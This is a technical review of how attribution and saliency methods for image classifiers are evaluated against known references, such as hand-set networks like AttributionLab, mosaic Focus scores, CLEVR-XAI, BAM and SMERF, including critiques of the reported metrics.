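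A full mask also penalises methods designed to return a minimal sufficient set. If a method returns only square A under the "A or B" rule, all of its attribution is inside a mask of both squares, but its recall and IoU are 0.5 and its soft F1 is 0.67. If any one of twenty squares is enough, returning a single square gives an F1 of about 0.10. Comparing the returned square with the closest minimal set would give the method a perfect score in both cases. Arras and colleagues point out that IoU more generally favours maps that cover a whole object, even though the classifier may rely on only part of it.

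The right mask isn't always obvious. To answer "How many objects are left of the grey cube?", a network has to find the cube and count the objects to its left. Arras and colleagues therefore made several masks for such questions, ranging from only the uniquely identified objects to every object in the scene. Enlarging a mask never lowers the share of the explanation that falls inside it, but it raises the share expected by chance.

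### Positive and negative contributions

All the scores in the table can ignore signs, and this can hide serious errors. If the first pixel supports the class and the second counts against it, the signed reference is (+1, −1, 0, 0). The map (−1, +1, 0, 0) has both signs wrong, yet its unsigned F1 is 1.

Zhang and colleagues use signed scoring, which compares the positive part of the map with the positive part of the reference, and the negative part with the negative part. DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, passed their test when they ignored signs but failed on both the positive and negative parts when they scored them separately. They also observed positive and negative values on neighbouring pixels of similar colour. A mismatch between logit and probability would not explain opposite signs within a single colour, because all pixels of that colour affect any output of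 their network in the same way.

### Image mosaics

Arias-Duart and colleagues put photographs of different classes together in a mosaic, generate an explanation for one class, and measure how much of the positive attribution falls on photographs of that class. This measure, called Focus, requires no drawn masks and works with existing classifiers and datasets. They found LRP and Grad-CAM consistently reliable, while SmoothGrad and integrated gradients produced maps that hardly depended on the class.

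Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, extended the score to negative attribution. Their mosaics have four photographs, two of the target class and two of others, so the chance level is 0.5. They treat positive attribution on the target photographs and negative attribution on the others as correct, and the reverse as errors. Suppose a map has these totals, ignoring the minus signs:

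| | Positive attribution | Negative attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Target photographs | 6 (true positive) | 1 (false negative) |
| Other photographs | 2 (false positive) | 3 (true negative) |

Precision, or the Focus score, is 6/8 = 0.75. Sensitivity, or recall, is 6/7 = 0.86. Specificity, the negative share of attribution on the other photographs, is 3/5 = 0.60, and accuracy is 9/12 = 0.75.

Specificity is hard to interpret. A map that leaves the other photographs blank may explain the target's logit perfectly, but its specificity is undefined (0/0). B-cos networks, which are designed to produce their own explanations, had high precision but near-zero specificity in the 2024 study because their maps contained hardly any negative values. The low specificity may reflect how those maps express importance more than whether they mark the right photographs.

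Using this reference also means assuming that the evidence for a class is mostly in photographs of that class. Fresz and colleagues tried an easy pair of classes, tabby cats and sports cars, and a hard pair, two similar breeds of mountain dog. As expected, precision was much lower for the dogs, but this doesn't mean the explanations were worse, since a classifier may well find evidence for one breed in a picture of the other. Rao and colleagues had already removed this doubt in 2022 by modifying the classifier so that each output could use only one photograph in the mosaic.

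### Testing the scores

A score meant to help people choose a method should rank the methods similarly from one image to the next. Fresz and colleagues measured this consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and about 0 if the rankings are random. For precision on ResNet50, alpha was 0.88 with cats and cars and 0.71 with mosaics from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For VGG11, alpha never reached 0.6.

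These figures show that precision ranked methods fairly consistently on one network, but the ranking could still be wrong, because a score can be wrong in the same way on every image. Different scores usually ranked the methods differently, and no method did well on all of them. Fresz and colleagues acknowledge that a method could get perfect precision by marking a single pixel in the right photograph. The share inside has the same flaw, and a method could get perfect recall by marking every pixel. Reporting precision and recall together, along with the score of a uniform map, would reveal both problems.

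Gipiškis and Kurasova examined eleven surveys published between 2021 and 2025 and found that few proposals for new metrics include any analysis of sensitivity or stability. Different papers also use the same name for different calculations. Gipiškis and Kurasova propose an evaluation card that would require the inventors of a metric to describe its known failures and how an explanation method could score well without being any better.

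Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti cite several studies that tested existing metrics and found many of them unreliable, which they attribute largely to the lack of an external reference. Even with a reference, though, choosing a score remains a problem. In their experiment with bird silhouettes, LIME ranked last of six methods by similarity and first by AUC-Borji. In the 2023 comparison by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, guided backpropagation ranked first of thirteen methods by earth mover's distance and seventh by similarity on one of the datasets. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute such gaps to faint background noise, which lowers similarity but, they say, has little effect on the distance. The effect on the distance can't always be small, because faint values spread over a large background add up and must be moved a long way.

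## Classifiers whose rules are written by hand

When an attribution method scores badly on a trained network, either the method is at fault or the network has learned something other than the designed rule. Lee and colleagues call this ambiguity the blame problem, a term that also appears in the title of *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023). Even good training does not quite remove the ambiguity. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) uses an exact rule that assigns an image to one class if circular frames cover more of it than square ones, and to the other if they cover less. But the network trained on these images only approximates the rule, so according to the paper, some mismatch between maps and reference is to be expected with any method.

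Setting the weights by hand avoids the problem because no training takes place. Zhang and colleagues did this for AttributionLab after a network they had trained ignored half the features they had designed for it.

### A network that counts colours

AttributionLab's main classifier has the same kinds of layers as an ordinary convolutional network. Its images are 224 by 224 pixels and contain four shapes, each in its own colour, on a dark grey background (RGB 20, 20, 20). About half the pixels in each shape, chosen at random, have the background colour. The class is the colour with the most pixels.

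The network's basic operation is ReLU(x), which equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Two layers of ReLUs can test whether a whole number x is greater than i:

I₍>i₎(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

This gives 1 if x is greater than i and 0 if it isn't. A number is equal to N if it is greater than N − 1 but not greater than N, so a detector for the number N is

I_N(x) = ReLU(I₍>N−1₎(x) − I₍>N₎(x))

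A colour consists of three numbers. To detect the colour (R, G, B) in a pixel with the values (r, g, b), the network adds three number detectors and subtracts 2:

C(r, g, b) = ReLU(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2)

The result is 1 only if all three values match.

Suppose a detector looks for exactly the orange (255, 127, 0), and a pixel has these values. For the green value, I₍>126₎(127) = ReLU(1 − 0) = 1 and I₍>127₎(127) = ReLU(0 − 0) = 0, so the detector for 127 gives 1. The red and blue detectors also give 1, and C = ReLU(3 − 2) = 1. If the green value were 128, both "greater than" units would give 1, their difference would be 0, and C would be ReLU(2 − 2) = 0. An invisible change of one brightness level therefore removes the pixel from the count.

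The next layers add up the detections for each colour, most simply with kernels whose weights are all 1. In a 6 by 6 image, for example, a 3 by 3 kernel produces four partial counts, and a 2 by 2 kernel adds them. Trained networks rarely have such regular weights, so Zhang and colleagues also built a version with irregular ones. Several kernels look at the same pixels with different weights, and a second layer combines their outputs so that each pixel's weights still add up to 1. For example, if one kernel gives two pixels weights of 0.3 and 0.8 and another gives them 0.7 and 0.2, adding the outputs counts each pixel once. The weights in this example must be non-negative, because a ReLU after each kernel would otherwise cut off negative partial sums. The totals are the logits, to which the network applies softmax.

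Finally, the network imitates the erratic behaviour of trained networks on unfamiliar images. It has redundant channels, which respond to any colour that is neither one of the class colours nor the background:

R(r, g, b) = ReLU(1 − Σᵢ Cᵢ(r, g, b))

The sum has to include a detector for the background colour, or the background would activate the channels. The channels' output goes into the counting layers with random weights, so an unfamiliar colour changes the counts unpredictably. The table shows what happens to four different pixels when orange is one of the class colours.

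| Pixel | Orange detector | Redundant channels |
|---|---|---|
| Orange (255, 127, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Almost the same orange (255, 128, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Background (20, 20, 20) | 0 | 0 |
| Black (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |

To show that hand-set networks can be of realistic size, Zhang and colleagues compare their network for counting white pixels with ResNet-8, a small standard network. Theirs has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, while ResNet-8 has 10 layers and 1,227,594 parameters. Ten of the 17 layers count the white pixels, and the other seven compute the remainder when the count is divided by 30.

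### Segments and baselines

LIME's score on the colour counter depended heavily on how the tester divided the image into regions. Two common segmentation algorithms, Quickshift and Felzenszwalb, led to noticeably different scores, and the newer Segment Anything Model led to much better ones. Even with perfect outlines of the shapes, LIME's soft precision could not be much above 0.5, because about half the pixels inside each outline are background and LIME gives every pixel in a region the same value.

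Zhang and colleagues also tried the newer segmentation on photographs, with two networks trained on ImageNet. The maps became less noisy and more plausible, meaning closer to what people would expect. Without a reference for those networks, we can't tell whether the maps also became more faithful.

Integrated gradients and occlusion depended just as much on the removal value. Both were much more precise with the true background colour than with black, although the two colours differ by only 20 of 255 brightness levels. With black as the baseline, integrated gradients gave background pixels apparently random positive and negative values.

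This happens because, under the formulas, turning an orange pixel the colour of the background only lowers the orange count by 1, while turning it black also activates the redundant channels, which change the counts by a random amount. Turning a background pixel black activates these channels too, so the background does matter when the baseline is black. A map that marks the background may therefore accurately show the effect of turning pixels black. The result is strong evidence that the choice of baseline matters, but weak evidence against the two methods.

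The same problem affects the finding about DeepSHAP, which located the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. Zhang and colleagues ran it with a black baseline. Relative to black, two neighbouring orange pixels can have effects of opposite sign, because the random weights of the redundant channels differ from one position to the next. DeepSHAP's mixed signs could therefore be partly correct for the baseline it used. The baseline can't be the whole explanation, because the background pixels should then also have received substantial values, and DeepSHAP mostly left them blank. A run with the baseline (20, 20, 20) would help to determine how much the black baseline contributed to the mixed signs.

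Black is the true background in the network that counts white pixels. On that network, DeepSHAP, integrated gradients and LRP all had nearly perfect precision and recall on almost every image. The scores didn't account for signs, so they don't show whether DeepSHAP's signs were right.

### Deletion tests and unseen colours

Because the colour counter has a reference, Zhang and colleagues could use it to check the tests that people use without one. They examined the deletion test and two others, insertion and Sensitivity-N. Insertion starts with a blank image and adds pixels in order of rank. Sensitivity-N repeatedly replaces N random pixels and measures the correlation between the change in the output and the sum of those pixels' attributions. All three tests used black for the replaced pixels or the blank image.

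They ranked eight attribution methods by each test and by agreement with the reference, then compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They did this for a network with the unseen-colour effect and for one they describe as lacking it. The table gives the correlations they report, then those calculated from the ranks they print.

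| | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the effect, as reported | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Without it, as reported | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| With the effect, from the printed ranks | −0.36 | −0.19 | 0.02 |
| Without it, from the printed ranks | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.43 |

In both sets of figures, the tests agree better with the reference when unseen colours have no effect. But the reference ranking also differed between the two networks. It used only the pixels of the winning colour for the network with the effect, and the pixels of all four colours for the other. The deletion test ranks the eight methods in the same order in both cases, so the whole rise in its correlation comes from the change of reference.

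Comparing both sets of test results with the reference ranking for the second network can reduce this problem. The correlation for insertion then rises from 0.50 to 0.76, while deletion stays at 0.67 and Sensitivity-N rises only from 0.40 to 0.43. This is a rough check, because the methods' maps may also differ between the two networks. There is further uncertainty because the second network is described at one point as still having the redundant channels.

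Most of the change in the insertion ranking comes from DeepSHAP, which moves from last place to first. Insertion depends on adding the winning colour's pixels before the others, so a method that scrambled the signs of relevant pixels would be unlikely to come first. DeepSHAP's rise therefore supports the suspicion that the black baseline caused much of its poor performance.

For the network that counts white pixels, the three tests had correlations of 0.94, 0.98 and 1.00 with the reference. This is only weak evidence that deletion tests work when replacement colours are familiar. The tests modified for this network count the steps that change the output, and a step does so exactly when it alters a white pixel. The white pixels are also the reference mask, so these tests compare each map with something very close to the reference.

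The network was built with redundant channels that respond to black, which is therefore stronger evidence against black replacement pixels than the correlations are. Jain and colleagues found the same problem in trained networks, but the size of the effect in AttributionLab depends on random weights that its makers chose.

### The peak of the detector

The formulas also reveal a difficulty for methods that use gradients. What follows is a derivation, not an experimental result. For whole numbers, the number detector gives 1 at N and 0 everywhere else. Between whole numbers, which the gradient depends on, it simplifies to

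I_N(x) = max(0, 1 − |x − N|)

The graph is a tent that rises from 0 at N − 1 to 1 at N and falls back to 0 at N + 1. Every pixel that the network counts is exactly at the peak. The slope is +1 just below the peak and −1 just above it, so the derivative does not exist at the peak.

Software returns a number anyway. ReLU has a corner at 0, where its slope could be anything from 0 to 1, and each software library has to choose a value. If that value is c, the chain rule gives

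slope of I_N at N = (1 − c) − c²

where 1 − c comes from the "greater than N − 1" unit and c² from the "greater than N" unit. With c = 0, the usual choice, the slope is +1. With c = 1, it is −1. The colour detector passes this slope on unchanged.

A plain gradient map of the orange logit would therefore be positive at orange pixels under one convention and negative under the other, although the network's output for every actual image is the same. Under the usual convention the signs match the reference, but only by coincidence, because a slope of +1 implies that a slightly brighter pixel would count for more, when it would no longer count at all.

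The consequences differ between gradient methods:

- **SmoothGrad** gives counted pixels values close to zero. If its noise is small and symmetric, half the noisy copies of such a pixel fall on the rising side of the tent and half on the falling side, so the slopes cancel. Larger noise mostly lands outside the tent, where the slope is zero as well.
- **Guided backpropagation** drops the falling side of the tent, whose signal is negative, so the slope is +1 whichever convention the software uses. The method gets the winning colour's pixels right because it ignores half of the calculation.
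- **Grad-CAM** is not affected, because Zhang and colleagues applied it in the counting layers, after the colour detector.

Integrated gradients avoids the peak, but a numerical approximation of it can miss the orange detector's response. On the straight line from the background (20, 20, 20) to orange (255, 127, 0), the three values change by 235, 107 and 20 levels, 362 in total. The detector stays at 0 until the remaining differences add up to less than 1, which happens only in the last 1/362 of the path. Software approximates the integral by calculating the gradient at a limited number of points. With 100 points, each in the middle of its own step, the last is at 99.5% of the path, before the detector responds, so the orange detections would contribute nothing. An exact calculation for the orange logit gives the pixel the correct total of 1, but divides it into 0.649 for red, 0.296 for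 green and 0.055 for blue, even though changing any one of the three values would remove the pixel from the count.

Changing the detector's formula would not solve the problem, because any smooth function that responds most strongly to one exact shade has a slope of zero at that shade. Its gradient would therefore miss every pixel the network counts. A fairer test of plain gradients would use a classifier whose output rises or falls with brightness at the values that occur in its images.

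Lee and colleagues deliberately include a model with a sharp corner in XAI-Units. It is built around functions such as ReLU(x − 100), whose slope jumps at x = 100 while the output hardly changes. They supply no reference explanation for this model, and by default measure only how much an explanation method's values change when the input changes slightly. This seems right, since there is no single correct gradient at the corner.

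### A network made of logic gates

The colour counter only adds up single pixels. Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, built a convolutional network that recognises patterns and combines them with AND, OR and NOT. Its units limit their output to between 0 and 1, which makes the gates simple to build:

- AND adds its two inputs and subtracts 1.
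- OR adds its two inputs.
- NOT subtracts its input from 1.

Four convolutional layers detect pieces of 3 by 3 pixels and combine them into patterns of 6 by 6 pixels. Three further layers check which patterns occur at which positions in a 3 by 3 grid. One class requires a pattern at both of two positions, another at exactly one of them, and a third at none of four positions.

Brandt and colleagues obtain the reference explanation by tracing influence back from the class to the pixels. AND and NOT pass the full influence to each of their inputs, while OR divides it among its active inputs. This division is a convention for handling redundancy, and it gives each active input less credit than a minimal sufficient set would. They exclude images in which the absence of a pattern defined with OR would make the reference ambiguous.

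For a pattern that must be present, each pixel's reference value is its weight in the detector times its brightness, scaled by the traced influence. This choice affects the results. The table gives each method's deletion score and its correctness, which averages a form of precision and a form of recall over positive and negative pixels.

| Method | Correctness (higher is better) | Deletion score (lower is better) |
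|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| Gradient × input | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Occlusion | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| RISE | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| LIME | 0.41 | 0.16 |

The two top-ranked methods also multiply slopes by brightness, so they share the reference's definition of importance. Brandt and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that darkening pixels, as integrated gradients does, suits classes that require a pattern to be present. The ranking is therefore good evidence that these two methods work as intended on this network, but it doesn't show that the others are unfaithful under a different definition.

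The deletion score hardly separates the methods. RISE and integrated gradients tie at 0.13, although RISE's correctness is less than half that of integrated gradients. RISE's maps in this experiment had an offset that Brandt and colleagues could not explain, which may have lowered its correctness. But an offset that is the same for every pixel would not affect the deletion score, which depends only on the order of the pixels.

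Some of the failures don't depend on how the reference defines importance. When a class required a pattern at one position and the image contained copies of it elsewhere, Grad-CAM highlighted all the copies. The later layers discard the irrelevant copies, but Grad-CAM gives each grid a single weight for the whole image, so it can't distinguish between positions. This error is easy to miss in photographs, where a map that highlights every wheel of a car looks sensible.

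No method handled absent patterns well. For the class that requires a pattern to be missing from four positions, no map fully showed this requirement. For the class that requires a pattern at exactly one of two positions, only KernelSHAP, LIME and deconvolution (a relative of guided backpropagation) marked the empty position, and they did so only partially. Deconvolution seems to have marked it for the wrong reason, since it followed the part of the rule in which the missing pattern would have counted for the class and ignored the part in which it would have counted against it. This would be hard to discover without knowing the network's exact wiring.

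### Rules that are not networks

A hand-written classifier doesn't have to be a network. Guidotti's 2021 image classifier is a short program that looks for a pattern in a grid of cells, and it predates both AttributionLab and the network of logic gates. Brandt and colleagues point out that Guidotti's classifier is linear, so it can't be used to test how a method handles interactions between parts.

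Miró-Nicolau, Guidotti and colleagues also accept that rule-based classifiers of this kind can test only methods that work from inputs and outputs, such as Occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE. Grad-CAM and LRP need a network's layers, which a program that compares cells with a stored pattern doesn't have. Gradient methods need an output that changes gradually, but a program that outputs only yes or no has a gradient of zero almost everywhere.

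An even simpler reference comes from Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*. Their method, also called ShapBPT, approximates Shapley values for regions that it forms by merging neighbouring pixels of similar colour. To test it, they used 574 ImageNet photographs with outlines of the main object and a formula in place of a classifier:

score = number of visible object pixels / number of object pixels

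If an object has 1,000 pixels, each visible one adds 0.001 to the output, whatever else is visible. Each object pixel therefore has a removal effect and a Shapley value of 0.001, and pixels outside the object have a value of zero. The formula also needs no removal value, because it doesn't count hidden pixels, so it leaves less room for disagreement about the correct answer than most references do.

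ShapBPT scored better on this test than a version of SHAP that divides the image into rectangles, whether the methods could run the formula 100, 500 or 1,000 times. Rashid and colleagues excluded Grad-CAM and similar methods because the formula isn't a neural network. The experiment removes any doubt about what the classifier depends on. They call it fully unbiased, but it suits their method, which assumes that regions of similar colour have similar importance. The formula makes everything inside an object's outline equally important, and outlines often follow changes in colour. The result shows that ShapBPT finds whole objects efficiently, but it doesn't show how well ShapBPT would do with a classifier that relies on a corner of the object or a faint texture across the image.

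The models in XAI-Units are neural networks with hand-set weights, but they take tables of numbers instead of images. Each isolates one kind of behaviour, much as a software unit test checks one function of a program. In one model, a yes-or-no feature cancels the effect of a numerical one, just as a patient's normal temperature is no longer reassuring if they have just taken a drug against fever. With these tests, Lee and colleagues found an implementation discrepancy in a popular attribution library. XAI-Units also generates images, but these are meant for trained networks and come only with masks.

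| Hand-written reference | Form | Methods it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Guidotti's pattern matcher | Program | Those that use only inputs and outputs |
| Rashid and colleagues | Formula for visible pixels | Those that hide pixels or regions |
| Lee and colleagues | Small networks for tables | Gradient and input-changing methods, but not those that need image grids |
| Brandt and colleagues | Convolutional network | All the main families |
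| Zhang and colleagues | Convolutional network | All the main families, except that plain gradients depend on software convention |

### Transformers and the choice of weights

Writing a rule as a network makes it possible to test methods that use a network's internal layers, but it also requires choosing the weights, and many different sets of weights can compute the same function. Occlusion gives the same map for all of them because it uses only the output, while methods that use the internal layers may give different maps.

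Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, show how serious this can be for vision transformers. They study patch decoding, which applies the network's final classification step to its internal description of each patch, as if that description were of the whole image. Users expect patches on an elephant to get a higher "elephant" score than the background. With ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer, the average score was higher on the object than on the background in 98.4% of images. With DeiT-S/16, another vision transformer, it was higher in only 1.4%, so the maps were almost always inverted. Poor accuracy doesn't explain the difference, since all the classifiers they compared were highly accurate.

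Schaffer and colleagues then prove that infinitely many sets of weights let a single-layer toy transformer compute the best possible rule for a simple classification task. Some of these sets produce maps that highlight the object, and others produce inverted maps. The toy model, though not a benchmark for attribution methods, shows why one hand-set network is not enough to test a method that uses internal layers. Such a method may pass with one set of weights and fail with another, even though the correct answer about the input is the same for both. AttributionLab's two sets of counting weights are a step towards testing methods across different weights.

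No one seems to have hand-built a vision transformer with reference explanations for images yet, but compilers exist for transformers that process sequences of symbols. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that translates short programs into transformer weights, so researchers know the algorithm a network runs. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) describes a more restricted programming language that can express counting and compiles exactly into transformers with standard softmax attention. An image from AttributionLab has only five colours, so if each pixel is a symbol, finding the most common colour is a counting task on a sequence. Researchers should therefore be able to compile a transformer version of the colour counter, at least for small images, and check attribution methods for transformers against the same reference.

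The result would still differ from a trained transformer. Tracr stores each variable separately, which training rarely does, and its makers warn that results from compiled models do not necessarily apply to real ones. A method could do well because of this separation, or badly because it relies on something that only training produces. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes *InterpBench* (2024), a collection of 86 programs with matching transformers, which was meant to close this gap. Its makers train a more compact transformer until interventions on its parts have the same effects as interventions on the corresponding parts of the compiled one. This makes the weights more realistic, but knowledge of the rule then depends on how well the training worked.

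## Classifiers trained on images with a designed rule

Most benchmarks with known answers use ordinary trained networks instead of ones with hand-set weights. Their makers design images in which only one region determines the label, train a network on them, and treat that region as the reference explanation. They reason that since the network labels the images accurately, it uses that region.

Part of this inference is sound. If everything outside the region is unrelated both to the label and to what is inside, a network that beats guessing on new images must get information from inside the region. The images have to be new, because a network can memorise its training images by any detail. But the network can still depart from the designed rule in several ways:

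- It may use only part of the region.
- It may also use pixels outside the region, for instance to find where an object ends and the background begins.
- It may not use the region in every image. If the classes are squares and circles, a network can look for squares and answer "circle" whenever it finds none.

Several rules can therefore fit the same data equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001. In Zhang and colleagues' example of the square, a network could be 100% accurate whether it used the whole shape, its straight sides or just its corners.

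Lee and colleagues conclude from the Rashomon effect that references derived from synthetic data are trustworthy only for handcrafted models. This is right if accuracy is the only evidence about a trained network, but it seems too strict in general, because researchers can also test what the network has learned by running it on altered images.

### A counterexample with two training images

Zhang and colleagues trained a network on one image per class. The first image had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle at the top-left edge. The second had a round object in the centre and another at the lower-right edge. By design, both objects in each image were relevant. The trained network classified both images correctly.

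Zhang and colleagues then split each image into two, one with only the central object and one with only the edge object. The network scored 100% on the images with the edge object and 50%, the same as guessing, on those with the central object. They conclude that it relied only on the edge objects.

This is a very small demonstration. Each score comes from two test images, so 50% means one right answer and one wrong one. The scores also don't prove that the central objects had no influence. Suppose a network adds 3 for a round edge object and subtracts 3 for a rectangular one, does the same with 1 for the central object, always subtracts 2, and answers "round" if the total is positive:

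| Image shown | Total for the rectangles | Total for the round objects | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | −6 | 2 | 100% |
| Edge object only | −5 | 1 | 100% |
| Central object only | −3 | −1 | 50% |

This network uses the central object and still gets the same accuracies as the one in the experiment.

The general point doesn't need the experiment, however. A rule that looks only at the edge objects classifies both training images perfectly, so nothing in the data forces a network to use the centre. The dataset is also an extreme case, because either object alone gives away the label, and so does the position of the edge object, whatever its shape. Makers of larger benchmarks take precautions against such alternatives:

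| Precaution | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The same backgrounds for every class | The background as a cue by itself | Use of the background together with the object |
| Random positions | Location as a cue | Which part of the object matters |
| Distractors (irrelevant objects) that vary independently of the label | A rule that responds to any object | Small effects of the distractors on the score |
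| A unique cue, so that only one object predicts the label | Replacing that object with another | Using one part of the object in place of the rest |
| Tests of the trained network on altered images | Ignoring the object, if accuracy collapses without it | Effects too small to change the class, and erratic responses to unusual images |

### Useless backgrounds and distractors

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of geometric shapes placed on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The six classes are circles, squares and triangles, each either filled or empty. Colour, rotation, size and position vary at random. All classes share the same backgrounds, and the test backgrounds differ from the training backgrounds.

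Four networks, including a vision transformer, reached about 99% accuracy on the test images. Domeniconi and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that the regions behind the networks' decisions match the masks of the shapes. The design makes it very unlikely that the networks recognised the class from the background alone, but it doesn't show that they used the whole shape, or only the shape. For example, the background visible inside an empty circle matters, because filling the circle in would change the correct class. If the mask covers only the drawn line, a faithful map that also marks the inside gets a lower score.

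CLEVR-XAI, the benchmark by Arras and colleagues, adds distractors. Each of its 10,000 test images shows 3 to 10 objects in random places on a plain grey surface, and a network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions, each about a single object, and 100,000 complex ones. The correct region in an image depends on the question, so a method can't do well by always marking the same objects.

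Arras and colleagues trained a Relation Network, which combines a convolutional network for the picture with another network for the question. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. Objects often overlap, which makes it harder to recognise a shape from the empty space around it. Arras and colleagues acknowledge that the network could also use an object's shadow, which their masks leave out.

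Arras and colleagues tried to check their assumption with questions about colour, reasoning that an object's colour is visible only on the object. The scores were much the same as for all simple questions. LRP, for example, put 87% of its attribution on the target for colour questions and 85% overall. They infer that the network focuses on the target whatever the question.

This check is circular because it relies on the explanation methods under test. A method that marked the target regardless of what the network used would also score about the same on both sets of questions. Asking the question again after covering an object's shadow or replacing the other objects would test the network directly.

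The table shows how much of each method's attribution fell on the target, for simple questions that the network answered correctly. The last column includes only targets that cover at least about 1,000 of the image's 16,384 pixels.

| Method | All targets | Large targets |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 |
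| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.29 |

These figures are favourable because Arras and colleagues chose the settings that gave each method its best score. With a black baseline, integrated gradients scored only 0.27.

The network's design probably explains Grad-CAM's low score. The convolutional layers process the picture before the question comes in, so their grids are the same for every question. Grad-CAM therefore has difficulty singling out one object among several with similar features, as it did in Brandt and colleagues' network of logic gates.

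Guided backpropagation did better than earlier tests suggested it would. It put 58% of its attribution on the target and 72% on all the objects together. An edge detector that didn't use the network would not be expected to favour the target, so this method's maps do depend on the question to some extent, even though they had hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised another network's weights.

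### Removing the object or the scene

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, tested directly what their networks had learned. Their dataset, BAM, has 100,000 photographs of ten kinds of scene, each with one of ten kinds of object pasted in at a random place. Every combination of object and scene is equally common, so neither predicts the other. They trained one ResNet50 to name the object and another to name the scene, then tested both on altered pictures. Guessing would give 10% accuracy on either task.

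| Test pictures | Accuracy of the object network | Accuracy of the scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object on scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

This is strong evidence that the first network depends on the objects and the second on the scenes. The grey pictures differ from the training images, but the object network still classified them well, so they weren't unreadable.

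Yang and Kim use these results only for relative claims, such as that a pasted dog should get more attribution from the object network than from the scene network. This caution is justified because the objects do affect the scene network. Removing them made it more confident about most of the pictures it had classified correctly (86.7% according to the paper's text, 79.5% according to its table). A reference that assigned the objects zero importance would therefore have been wrong.

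In a second experiment, Yang and Kim pasted a dog into every picture of a bamboo forest and varied how many of the other scene classes also had dogs. The more classes have a dog, the less the dog helps identify the scene, so its importance should fall step by step. The measured effect was closer to a single drop, so most of the steps in a ten-step ranking based on the design alone would not have been real. When one to six of the ten classes had dogs, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 percentage points. With seven or more, the loss was never more than 2 points.

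Yang and Kim compared the attribution methods with the measured effect. Grad-CAM followed it closely, while guided backpropagation hardly changed and kept showing the dog's edges. These results differ sharply from those on CLEVR-XAI, but the tasks are also different. BAM's pictures have one pasted object, between a third and half the size of the scene, so a coarse map is enough to find it.

Yang and Kim also optimised a patch that looked like a dog but left the network's logits almost unchanged when added to a picture. They expected the attribution in that area to change by no more than 10%. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and the gradient gave the area much more importance than before in over 80% of the pictures. This is weaker evidence of error, because a patch can leave the logits unchanged if some of its pixels raise them and others lower them, and a faithful map would mark those pixels.

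### Testing every combination of objects

*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) presents SMERF, a benchmark that tests a network on every combination of objects its rule covers. Each image is a black square of 64 by 64 pixels that can contain a white letter (A or B), a large white box (10 by 10 pixels) and a small white box (4 by 4 pixels), all in random places. This gives 12 combinations of objects.

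The researchers trained networks on seven rules. Two are simple. One depends only on whether the large box is present, and the other only on the letter. The other five are complex and involve several objects. For example, one requires both boxes, and another depends on the large box if the small box is present and on the letter otherwise.

For the simple rules, the networks classified all the test images correctly. For the complex rules, the lowest accuracy on any combination was 90%. Many of the combinations differ in only one object, so comparing them is a form of intervention that uses only images like those in training. The results for each combination are therefore much better evidence about the learned rule than overall accuracy, which can be high even when the network gets one combination wrong.

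The network's score can still depend on objects that never change its answer. The large box has 100 white pixels and the small one 16. If the letters had fewer than 84 white pixels, a network could follow the large-box rule perfectly by counting white pixels and answering "yes" at 100 or more. Adding a letter would raise the count without changing the answer. A faithful map of the count would mark the letter, which would be an error under the SMERF reference. Measuring the score with and without the letter would show whether a network behaves this way.

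Kim and colleagues count a method as successful if more than half of its attribution falls on the relevant objects. On the simple rules, most methods met this threshold on average, but the gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation did not. On the complex rules, most averages fell below half. Only one version of LRP succeeded for every combination that contained both relevant and irrelevant objects, and only on the rule that requires both boxes. Integrated gradients highlighted essentially every object under every rule, so its maps could not show which rule a network followed. Scores fell further when Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums.

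Some of the drop on complex rules may come from the reference. In one rule, the class depends on the large box if the small box is present and on the letter otherwise. A large box in the first case, or a B in the second, means class 1. If an image contains both boxes and a B, the reference marks the two boxes as relevant and the letter as irrelevant. But removing the small box alone doesn't change the class. The large box and the B together guarantee class 1 whether or not the small box is there, so they are as good an explanation as the two boxes under Chockler and Halpern's definition.

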